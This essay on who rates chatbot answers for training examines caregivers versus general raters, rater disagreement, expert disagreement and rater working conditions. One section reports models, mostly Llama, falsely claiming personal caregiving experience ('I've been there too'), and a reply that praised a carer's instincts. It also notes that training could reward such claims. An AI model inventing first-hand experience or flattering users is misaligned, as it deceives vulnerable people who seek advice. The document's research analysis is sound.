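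Carers' own accounts suggest other qualities they might look for in an answer. In *Mapping Caregiver Needs to AI Chatbot Design* (2025), Shi, Yoo and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had cared for someone with dementia and who tried a chatbot based on GPT-4o in eight common situations, such as burnout and conflict with relatives. The carers liked that it answered at once and did not judge them. They worried about its reliability, how well it adapted to their circumstances and whether they might come to depend on it emotionally. A rater who sees one reply to one message can assess some of this, but has little chance to judge dependence. Shi and colleagues did not interview people without caregiving experience, who might have raised the same concerns.

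### What carers tell each other

If experience helps a rater, it may be because an experienced person notices what an answer leaves out. The answers carers give each other may show what those omissions are. *One Question, Four Voices* (Ni, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares four sets of answers to 85 requests for help from ALZConnected. The first set consisted of replies other carers had already posted on the forum. Four physicians shared the work of writing the second, and ChatGPT, using GPT-4, wrote the third. The fourth came from CareGPT, a version of GPT-4 that first looked up similar discussions in a collection of more than 50,000 caregiving posts.

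The chatbots mostly gave general advice about support, such as calling a doctor, contacting the Alzheimer's Association or arranging respite care, which gives the usual carer a break. The other carers covered more subjects. They described their own days, discussed how to get access to a parent's money and asked whether the family had power of attorney, the legal authority to act on someone's behalf. One had fitted locks high on the doors and said it was the only way to get any sleep. The physicians fell between the two groups. They wrote briefly and mostly about medical matters, but sometimes raised practical ones, noting for instance that assessing the patient's capacity to make decisions would also help with legal arrangements.

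A general rater could miss the need for power of attorney, for example. A person has to grant it while they still understand what they are signing, so a family that waits too long may have to go to court. Suppose a son asks how to stop his mother from paying the same bill twice. An answer about reminders, automatic payments and a kind tone may look complete to someone who has never had a bank refuse to speak to them. A carer who has had that happen may prefer a shorter answer that starts with a question about power of attorney.

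Ni and colleagues also used a language model to score how informative each answer was, from 0 to 1. The chatbots scored above 0.92 and the physicians 0.93, but the carers averaged 0.69. The carers' answers were also less similar in meaning to the original question, partly because carers told stories or brought up related problems. Three graduate students who had studied carers' forums scored a sample by hand, and their informativeness scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the model's. Trained people and a language model may therefore agree while both undervaluing an answer that strays from the question to something the carer who asked will need later.

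The carers' answers may be less useful than this suggests. Many strangers' stories don't apply to the person asking, and a carer with ten minutes to spare might prefer the chatbot's list. The chatbots' answers were easier to read by a standard measure, and the carers often used abbreviations that a newcomer would have to look up. Nobody asked carers which answers they preferred, and Ni and colleagues recommend doing so.

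The comparison also helped the forum cover a wider range of subjects, because a question could have replies from several carers but only one from each of the other sources. The researchers asked the physicians and the chatbots, but not the carers, to imagine a caregiver in their office and to be both empathetic and accurate, which encourages replies that read like a consultation. With a different instruction, the chatbots might have mentioned power of attorney too.

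CareGPT's results give reason to doubt that the model simply lacks access to the missing knowledge. Two people checked a sample of the posts it retrieved about carers' experiences and judged 83 percent relevant. Yet its answers still read like a consultant's and were hardly distinguishable from ordinary ChatGPT's on the researchers' measures. One possible reason is that earlier training had already rewarded that style, in which case the raters' preferences would matter more than giving the model better material.

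### Experience that a chatbot doesn't have

A chatbot can also imitate a carer. In *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026) first sorted 1,000 replies by people on carers' forums by how they used personal experience. In the largest group, about a quarter of the replies, the writers described dealing with doctors, care homes, insurers or lawyers. Other writers described living with grief, explained what had worked at home, admitted to the same guilt as the person asking, or described the point at which they could no longer manage alone.

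The smallest group, 47 of the 1,000, were warnings. In one, which the researchers paraphrased to protect the writer's privacy, a family thought turning off the stove would keep the mother safe, but she found another way to use it. Many people could suggest turning off the stove, but someone who has tried it may know that it isn't enough.

The researchers then had the three small models from their study of roles reply as peers, and read more than 600 of the replies. The models were good at reassuring carers that their feelings made sense and that needing help was not a failure. The replies also identified risks, but seldom included the kind of incident that makes a warning useful. One reply to a carer worried about scams included praise for her instincts for protecting her mother.

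Some replies, mostly from Llama, included explicit claims of personal experience, such as "I've been in similar situations" and "I've been there too". One Llama reply followed such a claim with a suggestion to make mealtimes more engaging. GPT-4o-mini usually wrote instead that many caregivers share such feelings. Some replies were more ambiguous and said that many caregivers "have shared with me", which could suggest that the model had talked with caregivers before.

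If raters prefer replies that sound as though the writer has first-hand experience, training could reward false claims of that experience. In the study of roles, general raters gave Relate replies the highest marks for understanding emotions, and the instructions for that role told the model to write as someone who "understands caregiving from the inside". Neither study reports whether replies with invented personal experience got higher ratings than replies without it.

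An experienced carer may be no better than an inexperienced rater at resisting a model's claim to have cared for someone. She might notice that a reply about mealtimes never mentions what went wrong at a particular meal. But she might also find the reply comforting and accept it, just as most physicists could not tell Collins's answers about gravitational waves from a fellow physicist's. Developers know that the model has never cared for anyone, so they can tell all raters, experienced or not, to reject replies that say it has.

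### A dinner that needs two ovens

Household tasks are easier to test than dementia care, because the results often appear the same day. Suppose a mother asks a chatbot for a week of dinners for four, on a budget of $75, with everyone eating at six. Answer A gives seven different dinners in a table, a shopping list arranged by supermarket aisle and a total of $72. Answer B is a plain list of five dinners, with two repeated as leftovers. A general rater could easily prefer A, which looks like more work and offers more variety.

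Answer A's dinner for Thursday is chicken thighs with a macaroni bake, both ready at six. The chicken needs 40 minutes at 425°F and the macaroni needs 35 minutes at 350°F. The chicken goes in at 5:20 and the macaroni at 5:25, so the mother needs two ovens for 35 minutes. She could bake the macaroni first, but it would have to go in by 4:45, with the pasta already boiled and the sauce made. If she gets home from work at 5:15, dinner will be late.

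Someone who cooks every evening might see the clash at once but not care, because she knows she could put both dishes in at 400°F and watch them. The fault matters most for an inexperienced cook, who is more likely to need the plan and follow it exactly.

The shopping list has another fault. Answer A includes only the cost of what each recipe uses, so it lists a spoonful of sesame oil at 25 cents, although the shop sells it by the bottle for $5. If six ingredients like this come to $1.50 in the plan and $27 at the till, the real total is $97.50. A good cook with a full cupboard may miss this because she already owns the bottles. Someone who has had to put things back at the checkout would probably look for it first. A dietitian might object to the amount of salt but miss both faults.

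Experience of cooking would be a poor test for choosing raters for this comparison, because someone who knows kitchens and someone who knows what it is like to run out of money notice different things. But raters don't need experience to find either fault once somebody has thought to ask about it. A general rater could check the ovens by writing out a timetable, and a language model could do it with a rubric for checking whether any steps need the same equipment at the same time. Experience would then matter most for whoever writes the rubric. That person would find it harder to anticipate everything that can go wrong in a family's week, such as a child who stops eating lentils on the third day.

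*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) shows how a developer could train a model and test it on cooking questions without anyone checking the answers in a kitchen. The researchers trained models on preferences from a Reddit forum about engineering and tested them on questions from one about cooking. A language model compared each new answer with the one forum users had preferred, and the researchers reported how often the new answer won.

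One version of this training raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate from 55 to 64 percent on engineering questions, but only from 61.4 to 62.0 percent on cooking questions. The same method did not improve the other model, OLMo 3 7B, on either subject. Learning what people prefer in engineering answers therefore did little for cooking answers, which gives developers some reason to collect judgements about each subject separately.

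The researchers also created cooking preferences automatically. A larger model wrote new answers, and the training data always ranked one of them above the forum answer. OLMo's best result on cooking, a win rate of 68.5 percent, came from this kind of data. A forum answer would have ranked lower even if it warned that two dishes would not fit in the oven together.

To check the language model's verdicts, the researchers had three people judge 60 items on each subject. Across both subjects, the people agreed with each other 69 to 77 percent of the time and with the model 62 to 80 percent of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the model could replace those three people. But agreement would be just as high if the people and the model had all overlooked the oven, so it doesn't show whether the winning answers would work in a kitchen.

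### An experiment with both groups

None of these studies had carers and people without caregiving experience judge the same pairs of answers without knowing the source of each, though such an experiment would not be especially difficult.

Researchers could take real questions from carers and have a current model write two answers to each, matched for length because raters tend to prefer longer ones. The two answers should be close in quality but differ in how much work they would require of the carer, since inexperience seems most likely to affect how raters judge that. In some pairs, one answer should contain a known practical mistake, such as treating a switched-off stove as a complete solution. Those pairs would have a right answer, so any difference between the groups of raters could not be merely a matter of taste.

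The raters should include paid care workers, people caring for a parent now, people who did so in the past, and people who have never looked after an ill or disabled adult. Past and present carers need separate groups because people who have come through an ordeal can be harder on those who struggle with it. Including paid care workers would help to separate the effect of having done the tasks from the effect of having cared for a family member. All the groups should have the same instructions, pay and time, and be as similar as possible in age and education. Each rater would choose the answer that would help the carer more over the next month and, separately, the one with the better tone.

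The study could be fairly small. Suppose general raters choose the more directive answer 58 percent of the time, close to the figure for Coach over Relate, and current carers choose it 48 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 390 independent votes from each group. Votes from the same person are not independent, so if each rater judged 20 pairs and their votes had a correlation of 0.05, each group would need about 750 votes, or 38 raters. At Lambert's estimate of one to ten dollars or more per comparison, two groups would cost about $1,500 to $15,000 or more, and all four would cost twice that. Detecting a smaller difference would take many more raters.

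Recruitment would take some care. Goel and colleagues, in their study of roles, warn that caregiving is an emotional burden and that large studies of carers raise ethical problems. It is a lot to ask a carer who has just had a terrible evening to read twenty accounts of other families' worst evenings. Shi and colleagues recruited participants by asking the moderators of carers' forums for permission to post an invitation. That seems a reasonable way to start, though it would miss carers who don't use forums.

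If the groups favoured the same answers, a developer could keep using general raters. If they favoured opposite answers, the pairs with known mistakes would give some indication of which group to believe. For the other pairs, researchers would have to test the advice, for instance by randomly giving families one of two answers that clinicians had judged safe, then asking two weeks later what they did and how it went.

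Researchers can't randomly assign people to have a parent with dementia, so carers might differ from other raters for reasons unrelated to caring. They can randomly assign cooking, however. They could recruit people who rarely cook and randomly choose half of them to make dinner from AI meal plans for a month, while the others read and commented on the same plans. Both groups would then judge new pairs of plans, and other households would cook from those plans and record the cost and when dinner was served. If the people who had cooked were better at predicting which plan would work, the month of cooking would be the likely reason. The experiment would still not show them what it is like to feed a family for years on too little money.

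## What disagreement between raters can and cannot show

Without an experiment like that, developers have to work with the votes they already have. They can't safely infer from disagreement that some raters don't know the subject, or from agreement that the raters do.

Suppose two raters compare the shower answers, and one picks A, the nine o'clock schedule, while the other picks B, the washcloth. One may have been careless and clicked A to finish the batch sooner. One may have lacked relevant knowledge, such as that a person with dementia can lose the ability to follow several instructions in a row. They may both expect the schedule to keep the father cleaner but have different values, so only one thinks this is worth a daily fight. Or the question may have been unclear, and one rater judged which answer was better for the father while the other considered his daughter. In every case the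 developer sees one vote for A and one for B.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) counts disagreement caused by inattention or vague guidelines as noise, and disagreement that comes from raters' beliefs and experiences as signal worth keeping. Inexperience fits neither category well. A rater who has never washed another person may be attentive and sincere and still be wrong about what will happen in the bathroom.

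Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two public collections of human judgements. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which every rater had only a slight preference or none. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. Length was the most common cause, at 38 percent in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2. For example, when someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other 53. An ambiguous request contributed to about a fifth of the disputed pairs in each collection, and an error in an answer contributed to 14 percent in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2.

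Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than mistakes. That may be right, but they inferred the causes from the answers without asking the raters. A rater who can't tell which of two care plans would work may pick the longer one, and this method would record her vote as a taste for long answers.

### How agreement can hide a mistake

In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs of answers about care, almost anyone can see which answer is better in 80 of them. In the other 20, the tidier answer would fail at home for a reason that people mostly learn by doing the task. General raters nearly all prefer the tidier answer in those 20 pairs, so they are right only 10 percent of the time, while carers are right 70 percent of the time.

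| | General raters | Carers |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 80 ordinary pairs | 95% | 95% |
| Right on the 20 hard pairs | 10% | 70% |
| Right overall | 78% | 90% |
| Two raters from the group agree | 89% | 84% |

Two general raters agree on a hard pair if both are wrong (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are right (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so they agree on 82 percent of the hard pairs. Two carers agree on only 58 percent. Over all 100 pairs, the general raters agree more often than the carers but are wrong more than twice as often.

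These figures are invented, and real carers might do no better than other people on the hard pairs. Agreement rates couldn't show whether they do, because a developer can calculate them without knowing which answers are correct. Low agreement is also ambiguous, since the general readers in the fiction experiment had a kappa of only 0.08 but still leaned the same way as a group.

### Answers without an opinion behind them

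People sometimes answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when the same people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Many apparently had no view and answered anyway, perhaps to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

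Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some of the ratings used to train chatbots are non-attitudes too. They distinguish these from genuine preferences, from preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind, and from errors such as misreading the scale. To tell them apart, they recommend checking whether a rater is consistent. A developer can repeat an item on another day, reword it, show the same two answers in the opposite order, or check whether the rater's answers to different questions about the same value agree.

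In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, the researchers found 136 pairs of near-identical requests where the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. More than half of these pairs had different replies, so the change in score may have been reasonable. Only 44 pairs had the same reply from the same model to the same request, and the scores in those pairs differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

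Ghafouri and colleagues judged 25 of the 44 cases to be non-attitudes and 14 to be preferences constructed on the spot. In one of those 14, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model received scores of 87 and 54. A person could see that reply as either balanced or evasive. The researchers selected the 44 cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the figures don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

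Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the effects of rewording in a second collection, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), by picking out three pairs of requests they considered equivalent. For *PluriHarms*, 100 people had scored how harmful each of 150 mostly borderline requests to an AI was, from 0 to 100. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

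But not all of these pairs were quite equivalent. In one, the first request is about how a security researcher would find weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them". The second is for "detailed steps" and omits that restriction, so a rater could reasonably score it as more harmful.

#### The 18.6 percent figure

The paper's main result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of the requests and moves the average score by over 13 points. For this, the researchers used another measure of consistency. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as harm to children, and calculated a ratio for each rater:

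inconsistency = variance of her scores within a theme / average variance of random sets of her scores of the same size

A ratio well below 1 means she gives similar scores to requests on the same theme, while a ratio near 1 means her scores vary as much within a theme as across all themes.

The paper's appendix suggests smaller effects. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took the majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters, instead of from all of them, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11 percent. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 requests. The 18.6 percent appears to be the sum of these two results, although no developer would filter both ways. Some verdicts would probably also change if the researchers divided the raters at random, because so many requests are borderline.

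The 13 points are the difference between the two halves' average scores, and the more consistent half saw more harm. Because the halves are about the same size, dropping the less consistent one would move the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

The ratio is also a doubtful measure of consistency. Li and colleagues deliberately included both mild and severe requests, so a rater who gives 10 to a question about keeping children safe and 95 to a request for ways to harm them will have widely varying scores within that theme. A rater who reacts to the topic and gives both requests 90 will look more consistent, and also stricter. This could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness.

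None of these tests measures inexperience. A rater who firmly believes that people with dementia refuse to wash out of stubbornness may pass them all by giving the same answer every time, however the question is worded. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit: someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look consistent even if the developer meant something else. An experienced carer, though, may waver between two answers because she has seen both approaches work.

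### The format of the question and the background of the rater

The way a developer asks for a judgement also affects where raters disagree. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students in computer science judge the same chatbot answers in two formats, scoring each answer separately from 1 to 5 and choosing the better of two. The students agreed about which answer was better almost equally often in both formats, with kappas of 0.38 and 0.40, but the items they disputed most strongly overlapped by only about a quarter.

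Individual students also often changed their minds between formats. The preference implied by a student's separate scores matched their direct choice 60 percent of the time. Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format, and the student reversed the preference in 12 percent of cases. Nobody used the same format twice, so some of these mismatches may be ordinary inconsistency unrelated to the format. "Quality" was also deliberately left undefined in the instructions, so students could have judged different things on different days.

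Raters' backgrounds seem to make a small but systematic difference. In PluriHarms, people who had encountered more abuse online scored the requests as more harmful, and more educated people scored them as less harmful. Raters' traits explained 2.3 percent of the variation in scores, or 6.9 percent when Li and colleagues included combinations of traits. Most of the variation came from differences between the requests.

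Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed these ratings and found that experience of online abuse did not predict how inconsistent a rater was. That experience, the closest thing to lived experience in this collection, was associated with a different view of what is harmful but not with greater consistency. Filtering raters by consistency would therefore not select for it. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that people with relevant lived experience are rare on general crowd-work sites, so majority voting could also discard their judgments.

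### When experts disagree

A developer worried about inexperienced raters can hire experts and use their judgements as a gold standard for marking other raters and models. This works best if different experts would give much the same judgements.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to score 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists practised with the scales together for 90 minutes, then scored eight qualities of each reply from 1 to 5. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters give identical scores, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Values below 0.4 conventionally indicate poor agreement. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide than about replies on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

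Raters agreed least on how well a reply made clear the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

Jafari and colleagues identified three clinical outlooks in the interviews. One psychiatrist put safety first, another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third emphasised cultural context. One of them remarked that there is no objective test for a good response. The researchers conclude that the psychiatrists disagree on principle and that more practice with the scales would not resolve this.

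The scores for the limits of an AI are weaker evidence for this than the researchers suggest. All three psychiatrists could have checked whether a reply said it came from an AI, and they would almost certainly have agreed. They apparently disagreed about whether the scale required such a reminder. A clearer criterion would have removed much of this disagreement, though somebody would still have had to decide what chatbots ought to say, and that decision may well depend on values.

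The study also had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so its results can't separate the effect of an outlook from a personal habit. No psychiatrist scored the same reply twice, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement came from ordinary inconsistency in each rater's own scoring. The intraclass correlation, like the kappa in the study of empathy, falls when one rater is simply stricter than another. The paper describes 5 on the harm scales as the best score in one place and the most harmful in another, so it is unclear whether the psychiatrist who gave the lowest scores on other qualities thought the replies unusually dangerous or unusually safe.

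#### Physicians and counsellors

A much larger collection of expert judgements shows less difference between individuals. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians of whether AI answers to medical questions met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases, but differences in leniency explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in their verdicts. The choice of criterion explained 15.8 percent, and the remaining 81.8 percent depended on the particular case or on chance.

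Some of the questions had been labelled in a separate group process by what made them uncertain. Physicians disagreed on 28.0 percent of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked information needed for an answer. They disagreed on 13.4 percent of cases where the medical evidence was unsettled, almost the same as the 13.2 percent where neither problem applied. Experts therefore seem to disagree more when they have to guess at missing details than when medicine has no firm answer.

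But those labels explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, and some of the rest may be individual physicians' inconsistency. No physician judged the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same borderline breast biopsy twice gave the same diagnosis only 53 percent of the time.

If experts are merely inconsistent, a developer can get a more reliable score by averaging theirs. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), eight to ten counselling experts scored each simulated session between an AI counsellor and an AI client. On four of the five scales, the reliability of a single expert's score was only 0.20 to 0.26. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an average of nine such scores would have a reliability of about 0.69 to 0.76.

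On the fifth scale, a single expert's reliability was 0.03, too low for averaging the experts' scores to help much. The scale rated how the counsellor handled a client's reluctance to change, and the experts complained that the simulated clients showed hardly any. Like the people who had to score a greeting, they had little to base their scores on.

Experts are still useful, but these results make it risky to treat one expert's scores as the answer key. A general rater's disagreement with an expert also means little unless it is greater than the disagreement between two experts. Averaging experts' scores is a poor remedy when they apply different standards. If one psychiatrist gives a reply a 4 because it suggests professional help and another gives it a 2 because it doesn't mention that it comes from an AI, the average of 3 reflects a standard that neither holds.

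### Separating ignorance from values

The cheapest way to learn more is to repeat some questions and check whether each rater gives the same answer. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5 to 8 percent of the items again, with at least 20 others in between. On a job of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5 percent adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. Raters who change their answers may be careless, guessing or torn between two good answers. A consistent rater could be well informed, firmly mistaken or expressing a value, so a developer needs other tests to tell these apart.

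A developer could test whether raters are missing a fact by supplying it. With the shower request, the developer could tell a random half of the general raters that a person with dementia may no longer be able to follow several instructions in a row, and give the other half an irrelevant note of the same length. Suppose 70 percent of those with the irrelevant note choose the schedule, compared with 45 percent of those with the useful note and 40 percent of experienced carers. Missing knowledge would then seem to account for 25 points of the 30-point gap between general raters and carers.

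If the useful note only reduced the figure to 68 percent, the general raters might have different priorities from the carers, or the carers might know something that a note can't convey, just as reading the weight of the juggling pins taught people less than holding them did. Some raters may also treat the note as a hint about which answer the developer wants, so the notes should favour the firmer answer in some pairs and the gentler one in others.

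The physicians' judgements make this test look promising, but Borgohain and Mariathas compared different questions. Nobody added the missing information to the same questions to see whether the disagreement went away.

The developer can use a different test for an unclear question, replacing "Which answer is better?" with "Which answer would leave the father less distressed a month from now?" and seeing whether the votes converge. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) also handles ambiguity and disagreement differently, and has people deliberate about disagreement.

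Comparing groups of raters can help when the relevant knowledge is hard to put into words. If family carers mostly agreed with each other and with paid care workers, but both groups differed from general raters, shared knowledge would be a likely explanation, because the carers and workers learned the task in different places. If the carers and workers each agreed among themselves but differed from each other, priorities or working habits would be a more plausible explanation. A care worker with six showers to give before noon may favour a schedule for reasons that don't apply at home. If family carers disagreed with each other as much as with everyone else, experience of caring probably wouldn't explain the disagreement on that question.

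Raters' explanations can suggest which facts to test. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to rate the fairness of a job advertisement and a skincare advertisement and to explain how their background affected their judgement. One worker rated the job advertisement "very fair", then realised that its requirement for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual applicants. Another wrote that she had no first-hand understanding of disability and tended to overlook the needs of disabled people. These comments point to gaps in knowledge or attention rather than different values.

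Other explanations were less informative. One worker highlighted the word "exclusive" without saying whether she approved of it, and another criticised the exclusion of people on low incomes but labelled her comment as about gender. The researchers had asked people to connect their judgements with their identities, which may have prompted connections they would not otherwise have made. People can also be sincerely wrong about their reasons, like the participants who tried to recognise dementia from transcripts. It would therefore be safer to use an explanation to choose a fact for the note test than to accept it as the cause of the vote.

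These tests can't always separate knowledge from values, because experience can change both. The woman who bathed her father for six years may have stopped insisting on a daily shower because she learned that his skin stayed healthy without one. She may also have come to see his refusal as a decision she ought to respect. A developer can tell other raters that his skin stayed healthy and see whether they change their votes. If they still choose the daily schedule, they may know as much as she does but give his refusal less weight.

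## Who is hired to rate AI answers

A developer would need to know which raters are carers before comparing them with other raters. AI companies say little in public about who rates their models' answers. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose even which annotation services they used, according to SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies. Outsiders know about the work mostly from leaked documents, workers' accounts and the companies' own descriptions of their expert projects.

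### Reading other people's chats

Cox's (2026) investigation for the technology news site 404 Media, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, found that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the replies. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's request, summarises what she thinks the user wants, then rates and critiques a set of replies. According to one instruction guide, replies should be helpful, accurate and "appropriately warm". Contractors also train ChatGPT to flatter less and to avoid presenting itself as a person, so they would presumably mark down a reply that claimed to have looked after a parent with dementia. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

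If OpenAI keeps the raters' summaries, it can see when raters disagree about the request rather than the replies, which a vote for A or B alone would not show. Given the shower request, one rater might write that the daughter wants her father clean, and another that she wants the shouting to stop, and each summary favours a different answer. The dashboard also sometimes shows what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include where they live. A rater with that information could have noticed that the American and Canadian helplines in the Carebot study were no use to someone in India.

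Leaked guides are good evidence of what a company asked for, but they don't show what raters do. For a second report, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to contractors who said colleagues had been fired for letting AI do their work. One contractor admitted to doing this and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. According to an internal document, OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, so a few accounts can establish that this happens but not how often.

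Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose replies at random or deliberately picked the worst one. A small share of random choices probably does little damage, as in the experiments with planted errors. Deliberately picking the worst reply does more damage, but the rater has to know which reply that is. On a question about dementia, a rater who had never cared for anyone might try to pick the worst reply and choose a better one by mistake.

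Raters who consult AI are a more serious problem. A rater who doesn't know whether a washcloth keeps an old man's skin healthy may be tempted to ask a chatbot. Andrew Lauzon, who rates Google's AI for the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic, has said that managers told raters to ask Gemini, Google's chatbot, instead of spending an hour on their own research. If many raters consult the same model, they will tend to repeat its mistakes, and the developer will record the repeated errors as independent human votes. OpenAI's contractors are told not to use AI, and Cox's sources said that reviewers look for signs of it, such as repetitive wording and very fast work.

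### Pay and time

Lauzon's account appears in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The workers' median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. They worked for 28 vendors, the firms that supply this labour to AI companies. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 percent said they were paid for time when there were no tasks.

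These figures can't describe the whole workforce. The union advertised the survey on social media and through workers' networks while campaigning for better pay, so dissatisfied workers were probably more likely to answer. The respondents also included content moderators and technical writers, not all of whom judge chatbot answers. But the report is good evidence that some of the people who train leading companies' models work under these conditions.

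Other raters earn far more. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes rates of $150 an hour and above for specialists such as programmers, lawyers and investment bankers. That is ten times the median in the union's survey, although it compares the top of one market with the middle of another. These specialists find work through brokers, including Mercor, Surge and Outlier, that supply people to companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Specialists are not always well paid. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a language specialist in Portugal who worked for Outlier said they earned roughly the minimum wage.

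Time limits may affect the ratings more directly than pay does. In the union's survey, 69 percent of workers had a target time for each task, and more than half of those workers said the target was often too short to do the task accurately. A former Outlier worker described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. Others said they went unpaid if they ran over the limit.

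Even a rater who bathed her father for six years would need a few minutes to imagine how the nine o'clock schedule would be going by the fourth day. If she has five minutes to read two long answers and write a critique, she may judge by the headings and tone, like anyone else. In that case, recruiting experienced people would improve the data less than their experience might suggest.

### Who gets which question

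Most of the available evidence suggests that raters have little control over whether the questions they get match what they know. In Project Lily, contractors choose their own tasks, but Cox reports that they see the user's request only after selecting one. Unless the task list reveals the subject, a former carer couldn't pick out the questions about dementia, and someone who knew nothing about it couldn't avoid them.

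Google used to tell the GlobalLogic contractors who rated Gemini's answers to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". In December 2024, it told them to stop skipping these tasks and instead "rate the parts of the prompt you understand", adding a note that the subject was outside their knowledge, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* (reposted by Kowatek), which recounts TechCrunch's reporting on internal guidance. Raters could still skip a task if much of the information was missing or the content was harmful. Google responded that its raters do many kinds of tasks and give valuable feedback.

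The change probably made less difference to questions about caring than to questions about law or programming. Someone who has never written code knows that she can't judge a program. The shower request is in ordinary English about an ordinary bathroom, so a rater might not realise it requires expertise, and would have rated it even under the old rule. The note in the new rule could even be an improvement, because the developer can see which ratings to trust less, provided that Google uses the notes and raters recognise what they don't know. The guidance is two years old and may have changed.

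More than 60 percent of the workers in the union's survey said they sometimes skipped tasks or passed them on because the target time was too short, and a third did so every week. Raters who skip tasks that take too long will tend to skip long and complicated requests, even on subjects they know well.

Companies don't always use the expertise they recruit. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that recruiters had wanted experts in particular areas of biology. Once hired, the PhDs did the same work as people without advanced degrees, except on one task that attracted many of them. Another worker, a business expert, had an answer marked down by a reviewer who wasn't one. A third spent a year learning to judge chatbots' accuracy and tone, but was then given different tasks every day that hardly used those skills.

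In the survey, 87 percent of workers said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training, with "regularly" meaning at least once a month. About 46 percent said this happened several times a week or more. The question was about training given by employers, which is different from knowledge of the subject. A retired nurse could understand a medical question and still not know what "helpful" means on the rating scale.

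Workers' reports of bad answers also need checking. An evaluator in Arkansas told the researchers that a model had suggested ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder that antipsychotic drugs can cause, and called this "completely false". But a 2013 guideline from the American Academy of Neurology rated a ginkgo extract as probably effective for it. The evaluator may still have been right to worry about people treating themselves. If they marked the answer down as a factual error, though, the reward model learned from a mistaken rating.

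One worker, a former victims' advocate, said she always signed up for material that others found distressing, because she knew from experience how to deal with it. But there is no sign that her employer had looked for someone with her background.

### Which knowledge companies pay for

OpenAI has been more open about the experts who help build its benchmarks, the standard tests it uses to compare models. Benchmarks aren't training data, and the people who build them may not be involved in everyday rating. But companies use benchmarks to decide what to improve, so their choice of experts indicates whose knowledge they consider worth buying.

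OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries on HealthBench, the medical test whose physicians Borgohain and Mariathas studied. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the doctors helped create 5,000 conversations covering 26 specialties. A researcher quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* said the test focuses on situations outside health systems, which would include many questions a family might ask. OpenAI sought medical expertise, but a family's question may be partly about how to cope overnight.

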